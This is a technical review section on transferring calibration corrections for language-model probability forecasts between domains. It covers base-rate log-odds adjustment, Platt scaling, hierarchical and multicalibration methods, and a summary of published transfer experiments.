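If only the base rate differs, an analyst can calculate the correction without any individual outcomes from the target. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a failure are

base-rate odds × P(evidence given failure) / P(evidence given no failure).

Label shift means that the fraction on the right is the same in both domains. Taking logarithms and subtracting the source's equation from the target's removes the fraction, which leaves

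target log-odds = source log-odds + (log-odds of target base rate − log-odds of source base rate).

Suppose the base rate is 10% among banks and 1% among hospitals. The log-odds of these rates are −2.20 and −4.60, so the correction from banks to hospitals is −2.40. A calibrated forecast of 20% for a bank has log-odds of −1.39. Adding the correction gives −3.78, or a probability of about 2.2%.

| Calibrated forecast for a bank | Corrected for a hospital | Simply divided by ten |
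|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.090 |

When the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, dividing a low forecast by ten gives nearly the same answer as the log-odds correction. When the base rate rises from 1% to 10%, multiplying a forecast of 0.20 by ten would give 2.0, while the log-odds correction gives 0.73. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, reports that the log-odds correction is popular in credit risk because it never produces a probability above 1. Banks estimate each borrower's probability of default from past loans, then adjust the estimates to the default rate they expect among current borrowers, whose outcomes they don't yet know.

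The formula needs calibrated forecasts to start from, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that most classifiers don't provide them. The analyst should therefore apply the source's calibration map first. With Platt scaling, the two steps combine into

new log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b + (log-odds of target base rate − log-odds of source base rate).

A language model, unlike a fixed statistical formula, may already adjust its forecasts for the difference in base rates between domains. When asked about a hospital, it may lower its forecast from 0.20 to 0.022 on its own because hospitals have fewer outages than banks. Subtracting another 2.40 from the log-odds would then give 0.002, about a tenth of the right answer. The label shift assumption fails in this case because the model's raw probabilities are lower in the target domain even for hospitals that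 do have outages.

An analyst can check the corrected probabilities by averaging them over all the hospitals, since the average should equal the target base rate. Tasche adds a second check using the implied AUC (AUC is another name for AUROC), which is how well the probabilities must rank the cases if they are calibrated. An analyst can calculate it from the probabilities alone. Label shift leaves the implied AUC unchanged, so a large change is evidence against label shift.

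In Tasche's example, the base rate rises from 1% in the source domain to 5% in the target domain, and the target scores are deliberately chosen not to fit label shift. The standard correction gives an average predicted probability of 6% and raises the implied AUC from 0.80 to 0.93. Tasche proposes choosing the slope and intercept together so that the average matches the new base rate and the implied AUC stays at its source value, which gives 5% and 0.80 in this example. This method assumes that the model ranks cases equally well in both domains, and confirming that requires outcomes from the target domain.

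Even these two requirements don't determine the answer. In the same example, a version of Platt scaling that uses the raw probability instead of its log-odds also meets both but spreads the probabilities differently. The average alone constrains them even less. An average of 0.01 could mean that every hospital has a probability of 0.01, or that a tenth of them have 0.10 and the rest zero.

The target base rate is often uncertain too. The previous section's record of 300 hospitals without an outage is compatible with a base rate of nearly 1% or of only 0.1%. At 0.1%, the calibrated forecast of 20% would become 0.2% instead of 2.2%. For low forecasts, an error in the base rate changes the corrected probability by almost the same factor.

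### Checking the intercept and the slope

Under label shift the base rate affects only the intercept, so a borrowed slope can still be right when the borrowed intercept is wrong. A simple model shows what the slope depends on. Suppose the raw log-odds follow bell curves of the same width for failures and for other cases. The correct slope is then

a = (mean for failures − mean for other cases) / variance.

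If the mean is −2 for failures and −4 for other cases, with a variance of 2, the slope is 1. If the model is worse at recognising failures in the target domain, and their mean falls to −3, the slope falls to 0.5. The slope depends on how well the model separates failures from other cases, not on the base rate, so it is most likely to carry over when the model has equally good evidence in both domains.

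An analyst with some target outcomes can check the two parts separately. The first regression adds a constant c to the log-odds of the borrowed map's forecasts, with the slope fixed at 1:

log-odds of failure = c + log-odds of corrected forecast.

If c is clearly above zero, the forecasts are too low overall. The second also estimates a slope, d:

log-odds of failure = c + d × log-odds of corrected forecast.

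If d is below 1, the forecasts are too spread out, and if it is above 1, they are too close together.

Suppose the borrowed map implies 12 outages among 1,000 hospitals and 24 happen. The estimate of c is about 0.69, which doubles the odds, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.1, so the map's probabilities are almost certainly too low overall. The slope is much harder to check. Even with 24 outages, its standard error would be about 0.3 if the forecasts were spread as in the previous section's example. A sensible approach is to update the intercept first and keep the borrowed slope until there are many more failures.

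Medicine has long dealt with this problem. Researchers develop a risk model at one group of hospitals, for example to predict death after surgery, and other hospitals use it on patients who may be older or sicker. Clinical statisticians call the check on the level *calibration-in-the-large* and the check on the spread the *calibration slope*. If only the level is wrong, a hospital can re-estimate the intercept from a modest number of its own patients. With more data it can re-estimate the slope, and with much more it can refit the weights on age, blood pressure and other risk factors.

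The parallel is limited because a clinical model applies a fixed formula to measurements that mean much the same at every hospital, while a language model's forecasts depend on which documents it finds and how the analyst words the question. Surgical deaths are also frequent enough at a large hospital for the checks to be informative within a few years.

### Sharing a map between groups

Fitting a separate map in the target wastes the source data, while using the source's map unchanged ignores the target's outcomes. A hierarchical method uses both. Murphy applies one to ForecastBench, whose questions come from nine sources such as prediction markets and economic databases:

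new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b + δₛ.

All sources share the slope a and the intercept b, and each source s has its own offset, δₛ. When fitting the map, Murphy adds a penalty of λ × Σδₛ² to the log score, with λ = 1. The penalty keeps an offset near zero unless the source's outcomes justify moving it, and a source with no outcomes gets the shared map.

The next table shows how this would work for groups of hospitals with low forecasts if the shared slope and intercept stayed fixed and the log score were summed over all cases.

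| Outages implied by the shared map | Outages observed | Change in forecasts, no penalty | Change in forecasts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | × 4 | × 1.8 |
| 6 | 12 | × 2 | × 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | × 0 | × 0.5 |

A group with no outages has its forecasts halved instead of reduced to zero. If a group has two outages and the map implied 0.5, the difference could easily be chance, so the penalty removes most of that correction. It leaves most of a correction based on 12 outages.

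Murphy reports that forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, an economic database. In the main version of the system, though, a simple statistical tool produced the DBnomics forecasts without the language model, so the difference may come partly from the forecaster rather than the source. An offset moves every forecast from a source in the same direction, which can correct overconfidence if nearly all the forecasts are on one side of 0.50. If they are too extreme at both ends, the source needs its own slope.

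The measured gains are small and preliminary. Murphy reports them on the Brier Index, defined as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better. With the language model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the index by 1.48 points on questions without a crowd forecast, and the hierarchical version raised it by 1.80. When the model was given a crowd forecast, the gains were 0.72 and 0.98, so the offsets added about 0.3 points both times. A gain of 1.80 points would lower a Brier score of 0.09 to about 0.080. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model used for the main results, Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain. The tests may overstate the gains because they left out one forecast at a time, and other forecasts on the same question could remain in the fitting data.

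Some sources are also too varied for a single offset. Among the benchmark's Wikipedia questions, the past frequency of "yes" was 0.00 for new vaccines and 0.99 for swimming records. An analyst who groups failure pathways only by industry could face the same problem, because stolen passwords and failed backups happen at very different rates in every industry.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, use a simpler rule. They fit Platt scaling once to all past questions and once to each group, then average the two sets of parameters:

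group's parameters = (1 − w) × global fit + w × group's own fit, where w = n / (n + 50)

and n is the number of resolved questions in the group. If the global slope is 1.0 and a group's own slope is 1.6, the result depends on n as follows:

| Resolved questions in the group | w | Slope used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 450 | 0.90 | 1.54 |

Tiwari and colleagues applied this version of Platt scaling only to their reference forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical models. Their main method used the same weighting rule and combined those forecasts with forecasts from four language models. On 4,974 questions, the calibrated reference had a Brier score of 0.0757 and the combination 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The best language model alone scored 0.0946. On 1,173 later questions, the combination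 was again slightly better, but the interval for the improvement included zero.

Most of that improvement did not come from shrinking groups toward the global fit. Without final calibration, shrinking the combination weights lowered the Brier score by only about 0.0002. The team did not isolate the effect of shrinking the Platt parameters, so the study shows that the rule is workable but not how much it helps a calibration map.

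The rule has a serious weakness for rare failures because n counts questions, not failures. For a group of 450 hospitals, it gives the group's own fit a weight of 0.90 whether there were 200 outages or one. Murphy's penalty avoids this because a single outage has little influence on the log score, however many hospitals are in the group. An analyst who prefers the simpler rule could replace n with the number of failures and choose a constant much smaller than 50.

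### Calibration within many groups at once

Both methods assign each case to one group, but a hospital can be small, publicly owned and overdue for a backup test all at once. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. For every group g and every forecast value v,

P(failure given forecast v, in group g) ≈ v.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* why a single group may not be enough. They estimated the probability that a language model's answers were correct. Computer-security answers with a confidence between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated as a group because overconfidence in some answers offset underconfidence in others. Their average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% were correct. When the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers,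 only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

The usual algorithm finds the combination of group and forecast value with the largest error, weighted by how often that combination occurs. It replaces the forecast for that combination with the observed frequency and repeats until no large error remains. On four question-answering datasets, adding groups based on the model's reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with grouping by topic alone.

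In the earlier example of untested backups, a forecaster calibrated separately for organisations that do and don't test their backups would give them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 respectively. Its average forecast would be right both in a domain where half the organisations skip the tests and in one where nine-tenths do.

The theorems extend this idea to other changes in the mix of cases. Let w(x) be how many times more common cases like x are in the target than in the source. If each kind of case has the same risk in both, then

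average error in target = average in source of w(x) × (forecast − outcome).

If the source forecasts have almost no error when weighted by w, their average in the target will be almost right. The analyst doesn't need to know w in advance, as long as the algorithm has checked a family of weightings that contains w or a close approximation. *HappyMap* (2023) describes the original result, in which such a forecaster estimates the target average about as well as the best reweighting in the family. This property is called *universal adaptability*, which *Multi-CATE* (2024) defines as a small bias in the average estimate across a broad class of unknown shifts.

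Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove a more general version. When no weighting in the family matches w exactly, the limit on the error grows with the distance between w and the best approximation in the family. They also prove that multicalibration itself can carry over, but only if the algorithm has checked the possible shifts in combination with the groups that matter in the target. This is a stronger result than a correct average, which would allow forecasts that are too high for half the hospitals and too low for the rest.

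These theorems all assume covariate shift, so they don't protect against a new attack method that makes the same hospital more vulnerable. They cover a change in the base rate only if it comes from a change in the mix of recorded features. If banks have more outages than hospitals because of something the analyst didn't record, multicalibration on the recorded features will not correct for it.

The guarantees are also weak for small probabilities. Suppose the weighted error in the source is at most 0.001, and the target consists entirely of a group that makes up 5% of the source. Ye and Li's limit on the average error in the target is then 0.001 / 0.05, or 0.02. That limit is acceptable for a failure rate of 30% but useless for one of 1%.

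In Ye and Li's analysis, the number of cases needed to meet an error limit grows with the inverse square of that limit, so a limit ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many cases. In their simulations, using more groups and narrower ranges of forecasts improved calibration but could slightly increase the overall prediction error. Stopping the algorithm early helped keep that increase small.

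Collecting more source data can't help with cases that the source lacks. If every bank in the source keeps its backups on a separate network and some hospitals don't, w is infinite for those hospitals and the theorems give no limit on the error.

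## Experiments on transfer between domains

Event forecasting provides the closest evidence on whether a correction for failure probabilities would transfer between domains, because its probabilities also refer to things that have not happened yet. Most other experiments applied corrections fitted on one set of exam-style questions to another, where the probability is the model's confidence in an answer.

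### Forecasting questions from another benchmark

Alur and colleagues refitted three of their corrections on a benchmark of forecasting questions that Halawi and colleagues released in 2024. They applied the refitted corrections to the AIA Forecaster's forecasts on the same 498 ForecastBench questions as before. Without correction, the Brier score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fitted on ForecastBench | Fitted on the other benchmark | Share of the gain kept |
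|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 | 52% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 | 14% |
| Straight line | 0.1119 | 0.1125 | 71% |

All three maps still improved the forecasts when fitted on one domain and applied to another. The gain from isotonic regression shrank the most, probably because a flexible curve also fits accidental features of the source data. The straight line kept the largest share of its gain, but that gain was small to begin with. Platt scaling had the best score of the three after transfer, although the differences are only a few thousandths and have no confidence intervals.

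The fixed slope of 1.73, which comes from the theoretical literature, scored 0.1076, better than any map fitted on the other benchmark. An analyst without ForecastBench outcomes would therefore have done better to use the fixed slope.

We can't determine from the scores alone what was wrong with the borrowed Platt map. Without an intercept, some slope between 1 and 1.73 would produce a score of 0.1104, but a slope that was much too steep might too. The source data could have made the slope too steep. Alur and colleagues warn that newer models may have learned the outcomes of an old benchmark's questions during training. If that happened here, the forecasts on the source questions would have been unusually accurate, and the fitted map would have pushed new forecasts too far toward 0 or 1.

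### The same slope on another forecaster

A fixed slope can also fail to carry over. When Yuan and colleagues applied the slope of 1.73 to their GPT-5.1 forecaster, its Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542, which is 1.7% worse. They did not test whether this change was larger than chance would produce. Alur is an author of both papers, and both tests used ForecastBench, but much else was different:

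| | AIA Forecaster | GPT-5.1 forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 498, resolved from July 2024 to June 2025 | 1,587, released from May to July 2026 |
| Share of the score from prediction-market questions | 15% | 50% |
| Forecast that the team corrected | average of ten runs | one run |
| Brier score before correction | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score with a slope of 1.73 | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

The forecasters also had different information. The AIA Forecaster did best on market questions when its prompt included the market price, while Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction-market websites.

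Averaging may explain why extremizing helped some forecasts and not others. A single run contains random error, which a slope above 1 magnifies. Yuan and colleagues describe the forecast they corrected as an average in one place, but its uncorrected score is that of a single run. The forecasts that benefited from extremizing, including the superforecasters', all combined several forecasts.

The published scores give a rough idea of how much averaging matters. The average of ten GPT-5.1 runs had a Brier score of 0.1417, which is 0.0100 better than one run. Averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of the variance between runs, so that variance was about 0.011, and a single run typically differed from the question's own average by about 0.10. For forecasts between 0.20 and 0.80, this is roughly half a unit of log-odds, or a variance of about 0.3. If the log-odds would have a variance of 2 without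 the noise (an assumed figure), the best slope for a single run is about

1.73 × 2 / (2 + 0.3) = 1.50.

A slope of 1.73 would be too steep for such forecasts but should still be better than no correction, so averaging probably explains only part of the failure.

Another result suggests that the forecasts needed a different correction. When Yuan and colleagues multiplied every forecast by about 0.95, the Brier score improved by 1.2%. That correction lowers the high forecasts, whereas a slope of 1.73 raises every forecast that is already above 0.50. The prompt is a less likely cause, because it included a warning that the evaluation would penalise overconfidence, which should have made GPT-5.1 hedge more and increased the benefit of extremizing.

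The difference in accuracy may also have mattered, because a forecaster that is more often on the wrong side of 0.50 has less to gain from extremizing. Alur and colleagues point out that extremizing helps only when a forecast is on the correct side of 0.50. It turns a forecast of 0.60 into 0.67, which lowers the squared error from 0.16 to 0.11 if the event happens and raises it from 0.36 to 0.45 if it does not.

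The two tests cannot identify the cause because so many things changed at once, but they show that a correction can stop working even when the benchmark stays the same.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* found another failure within event forecasting, on the Kalshi questions mentioned in the first section.

### Exam questions with the same kind of error

Answer confidence is a different quantity from event probability, but experiments on it are easier to run because researchers can check thousands of answers in a day.

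In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well Platt scaling transfers between three question sets. MMLU has multiple-choice questions, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Using five open models with between 7 and 31 billion parameters, they fitted each Platt scaling map on the first 30% of one question set and tested it on all three.

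The team measured the model's confidence in three ways. The most successful, semantic uncertainty, has the model answer a question 20 times and takes the share of answers that agree in meaning with the most common one. The other two used token probabilities and how confident the answer sounded to a panel of three language models. After correcting the confidence score, the team looked up expressions that matched it, such as "probably", and had another model rewrite the answer to include them. The panel then judged how confident the new answer sounded, and the team compared that judgment with whether the answer was right.

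The table shows how much the calibration error of the written answers fell with semantic uncertainty, averaged over the five models.

| Map fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

The average error fell for every pair of datasets, and it also fell with the other two measures of confidence. Maps fitted on SQuAD worked almost as well on TruthfulQA as maps fitted there, and vice versa, even though SQuAD tests reading and TruthfulQA tests resistance to false beliefs. On both, the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 0.33. On MMLU the excess was only 0.18, so a map fitted there made a weaker correction and reduced the error less on the other two datasets.

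All three sets therefore had errors in the same direction. The experiment could not test the effect of applying a calibration map from an overconfident domain to underconfident forecasts, but such a map would make those forecasts worse. Yeh and colleagues say that transfer depends on the domains having errors in the same direction.

Some maps fitted on another dataset did better than the map fitted on the target dataset. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a dataset with a weak bias has too little signal to fit a map well, so a map from a dataset with a stronger bias corrects more strongly. The main example is MMLU, where the TruthfulQA map appears to reduce error by 62% and MMLU's own map by 50%. But the published percentages and absolute reductions imply that MMLU's error before correction, which should have been about the same in every test, was about 0.21 when testing its own map, 0.18 when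 testing the SQuAD map and 0.33 when testing the TruthfulQA map. The MMLU column is therefore a poor basis for comparing maps, though the other two columns do not have this problem.

The rewriting may also explain why borrowed maps sometimes did better than local ones. With semantic uncertainty and a local map, the average calibration error was 0.06 for the corrected numbers but about 0.15 for the rewritten answers. A borrowed correction that was too strong for the numbers could have offset some of the error that the rewriting added.

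Every borrowed map reduced calibration error more than telling the models to express uncertainty did. That instruction reduced the error by about 2% on SQuAD and 6% on TruthfulQA, while the smallest reductions from borrowed maps, across all three measures of confidence, were 21% on SQuAD and 12% on TruthfulQA.

Lower calibration error did not necessarily make the confidence useful. On SQuAD, how confident an answer sounded predicted whether it was right no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The local map still lowered the calibration error by 43%, mainly by moving every answer's confidence closer to the overall accuracy of 56%.

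### Easy and hard mathematics

Corrections transfer much less well when accuracy differs sharply between source and target. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) moved corrections between two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and the harder GSMHard, and between two models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of GSM8K problems and 35% of GSMHard problems correctly, while Qwen3-4B answered 94% and 70%.

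For the transfer tests, confidence was the average probability the model gave to the tokens in its final answer. Both models' confidence was almost always close to 1, even when their answers were wrong. On GSMHard, Llama's average confidence was about 0.97. The table gives the ECE before and after correction. The last column shows the ECE when the team fitted isotonic regression on the target itself.

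| Source → target | Uncorrected | Borrowed isotonic map | Borrowed temperature | Target's own isotonic map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: GSM8K → GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Llama: GSMHard → GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Qwen: GSM8K → GSMHard | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Qwen: GSMHard → GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| GSM8K: Llama → Qwen | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
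| GSM8K: Qwen → Llama | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| GSMHard: Llama → Qwen | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| GSMHard: Qwen → Llama | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Corrections from the easy problems reduced the error on the hard ones, but most of it remained. Corrections from the hard problems worsened calibration on the easy ones in three of four cases. The exception was Qwen's temperature, which slightly improved calibration.

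The difference in accuracy explains this asymmetry. A map fitted on Llama's easy problems, where about 82% of answers are correct, lowers a confidence of 0.97, but not nearly enough for problems where only 35% are correct. A map fitted on the latter problems lowers confidence far too much on the easy ones. An analyst studying hospital outages would have the same problem with a correction borrowed from an industry that has many more or many fewer outages.

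Transfers between models failed differently. When the team applied Qwen's isotonic map from GSM8K to Llama's answers on the same problems, the calibration error rose to 0.62. Llama's accuracy was 0.82, and the largest gap in any bin equalled the average gap, so the map must have given practically every answer a confidence of about 0.20. This is probably because Qwen's confidences were even closer to 1 than Llama's. A confidence of 0.99 would have been unusually low for Qwen, and a sign that the answer might be wrong, but it was ordinary for Llama.

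Qwen's temperature from GSM8K did even worse, with an error of 0.82. That equals Llama's accuracy, which implies an average confidence close to zero. This is partly because the temperature divides the raw scores of every token in the vocabulary, so a high temperature spreads the probability over many thousands of tokens and leaves little for the answer. In a yes-or-no forecast, a temperature can't lower a probability of 0.99 below 0.50.

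Some of the successful transfers are also questionable. Applying the temperature fitted to Qwen on GSMHard reduced Llama's calibration error on the same dataset from 0.62 to 0.30. But only 35% of the answers there are right, so a map that lowered every confidence to 0.05 would also give an error of 0.30, and would count as a success if judged by calibration error alone.

### Slopes that stayed the same

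Ma and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each model whether its answer was true and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". They fitted ordinary Platt scaling, with a slope and an intercept, to this measure for five models on each set of problems. They did not apply the fit from one set to another, but the fitted slopes and intercepts can be used to check the previous section's theory. If only the base rate differs between sets, the slope should stay the same and the intercept should change by the difference in the log-odds of accuracy.

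| Model | Slope: GSM8K, GSMHard | Intercept: GSM8K, GSMHard | Change in intercept | Change implied by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53, 0.57 | 0.48, −1.74 | −2.22 | −2.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65, 0.79 | 1.07, −1.36 | −2.43 | −2.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.05, 0.07 | 0.46, −1.29 | −1.75 | −1.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39, 0.52 | 1.54, −1.38 | −2.92 | −1.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.18, 0.11 | 1.70, −0.18 | −1.88 | −1.86 |

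For Llama-3.1-8B, the slope hardly changed, and the base-rate formula predicted the change in the intercept to within 0.06. An analyst who knew only the model's accuracy on GSMHard could have kept the slope from GSM8K and calculated nearly the right intercept. The prediction was also close for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, fair for DeepSeek and poor for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's slope also changed. When a model's raw log-odds are far from zero, even a small change in the slope requires a large change in the intercept.

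On GSM8K, the slopes ranged from 0.05 to 0.65 across models, so the slope seems to depend much more on which model is answering than on how hard the problems are. For a hospital, this suggests borrowing the slope from the same model's forecasts in another industry rather than from another model's forecasts about hospitals. This is tentative, because both sets contain the same type of problem and the accuracies range from 26% to 96%.

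On a third set, SVAMP, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy (83%), slope (0.54) and intercept (0.43) were all almost the same as on GSM8K. But Qwen3-4B's fitted slope on SVAMP was −0.30, which would reverse the ranking of its answers. The model was right 94% of the time, so there were few errors to fit. Data from hospitals with few outages would have the same problem, so an analyst who gets a negative slope should suspect the sample before concluding that the model ranks hospitals backwards.

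When outcomes from the target domain are available, fitting a calibration map to a small sample of them may work better than reusing a map fitted on another domain. Ma and colleagues found that isotonic regression on just 50 target examples improved calibration substantially. Calibration improved with fewer examples on GSMHard than on the easier datasets, because a random sample of hard problems contains more confident mistakes. Rare failures would require more than 50 examples, since a sample of 50 hospitals would often contain no outage.

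### Predicting confidence before the answer

The corrections described so far change a number the model has already produced. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, instead trained new predictors on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The experiment covers five open models and nine question sets, grouped into factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics.

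Kale first trained a simple classifier on the model's activations after an answer to predict whether the answer was correct. Kale then trained a second predictor to reproduce the classifier's probability from the activations before the model started to answer. The second predictor can therefore estimate that probability without the model having to generate an answer.

The models' activations held more information than their stated confidence. Before the models answered, the best activation-based classifiers had an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.18 lower than stated confidence on factual questions and 0.20 lower on logical ones, but only 0.01 lower on mathematics. Kale reports that the second predictor recovered much of the benefit of waiting for the answer and transferred to other question sets within the same domain.

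Transfer within a domain is a weaker claim than transfer between domains. It is like moving a correction from one group of hospitals to another, rather than from banks to hospitals. The method also does more than a calibration map, because the predictor can change how the answers are ranked. It needs the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide for their main models. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kale could study only stated confidence.

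### Training models and people

Yuan and colleagues trained their reviewing model on outcomes from prediction markets and public datasets, and its Brier score on later questions improved by 11% for markets and 8% for datasets. Both sources were in the training data, so this is evidence of transfer over time, not to a new field. It leaves open whether training a model to forecast improves its calibration in general, which would let a hospital benefit without any correction of its own.

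The trained model also improved on questions whose outcomes the team had left out of the accuracy part of the training. Each was the opposite of an original question, such as whether a candidate would lose instead of win. The Brier score on these opposites fell by 20%, from 0.176 to 0.141, close to the 0.138 on the original questions. But the training also rewarded consistency between a question and its opposite, and both depend on the same facts. For the hospital, this would be like learning from questions about outages and then doing well on questions about avoiding them.

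Research on human forecasters also gives little reason for optimism about transfer. In their review of earlier research, Alur and colleagues write that people who forecast exceptionally well in one domain do not necessarily do so in others, and that even specialists often forecast events in their own field poorly. These findings concern overall forecasting skill, which includes ranking as well as calibration. Someone could learn to avoid overconfidence in every field and still forecast badly in most because they lack knowledge. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* similarly found that language models' calibration carried over between scientific domains but their discrimination did not.

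### When corrections carried over

The table collects the main transfer results. Percentages compare the borrowed correction with no correction, and lower scores are better.

| Study | Source → target | Quantity | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | Older forecasting benchmark → ForecastBench | event probability | Platt scaling | Brier score 3% lower, half the local gain |
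| Alur and colleagues | Older forecasting benchmark → ForecastBench | event probability | isotonic regression | Brier score 0.5% lower, a seventh of the local gain |
| Yuan and colleagues | AIA Forecaster → GPT-5.1 forecaster | event probability | fixed slope of 1.73 | Brier score 1.7% higher |
| *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* | Metaculus and Polymarket → Kalshi | event probability | standard post-hoc corrections | calibration worse |
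| Yeh and colleagues | SQuAD ↔ TruthfulQA | answer confidence | Platt scaling and rewriting | calibration error 50–57% lower |
| Yeh and colleagues | MMLU → SQuAD and TruthfulQA | answer confidence | Platt scaling and rewriting | calibration error 31–34% lower |
| Ma and colleagues | GSM8K → GSMHard | answer confidence | isotonic regression or temperature | ECE 11–34% lower |
| Ma and colleagues | GSMHard → GSM8K | answer confidence | isotonic regression or temperature | ECE two to five times higher in three of four tests |
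| Ma and colleagues | Qwen → Llama on GSM8K | answer confidence | isotonic regression or temperature | ECE about four to five times higher |
| Kale | One question set → others in its domain | answer confidence | predictor trained on activations | transfer reported |

Similar subject matter was a poor predictor of whether a calibration map would transfer. Maps transferred easily between SQuAD and TruthfulQA, which have very different questions, but not between GSM8K and GSMHard, which contain the same type of problem. SQuAD and TruthfulQA shared the direction and size of the models' overconfidence. An analyst can't observe that overconfidence for hospitals without outcome data, but can at least check whether the model's errors have the same direction in several other industries before using a map from one of them.

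The base rate mattered because the borrowed maps still reflected the source domain's base rate. None of these experiments adjusted a borrowed map for the target domain's base rate before testing it. The fitted values from the mathematical problems suggest that this adjustment would have corrected much of the error for some models, so the poor results for unadjusted maps do not mean that transfer would fail when the target's base rate is known.

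The evidence on flexible maps is mixed. Isotonic regression kept much less of its gain than Platt scaling did on forecasting questions, and it made Qwen's small error on GSM8K large. On mathematical problems, however, it did better than temperature scaling in five of the eight transfers and about equally well in a sixth. Two of those five were between Llama and Qwen on GSMHard, one in each direction, where most of the benefit came from lowering confidence that was much too high. Temperature scaling is unusually restrictive because it has no intercept, so these tests do not compare isotonic regression with full Platt scaling.

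None of these experiments tested failure pathways or the conditional probabilities of their steps, and none tested transfer for a set of events that happen less than 1% of the time. The choice of source domain matters far more at such low probabilities. The slope of 1.73 from event forecasting would change the hospital pathway's probability of 0.012 to 0.0005. The slope of about 0.54 that suited Llama's confidence in its mathematical answers, used without its intercept, would change it to 0.085, more than 170 times the first result.
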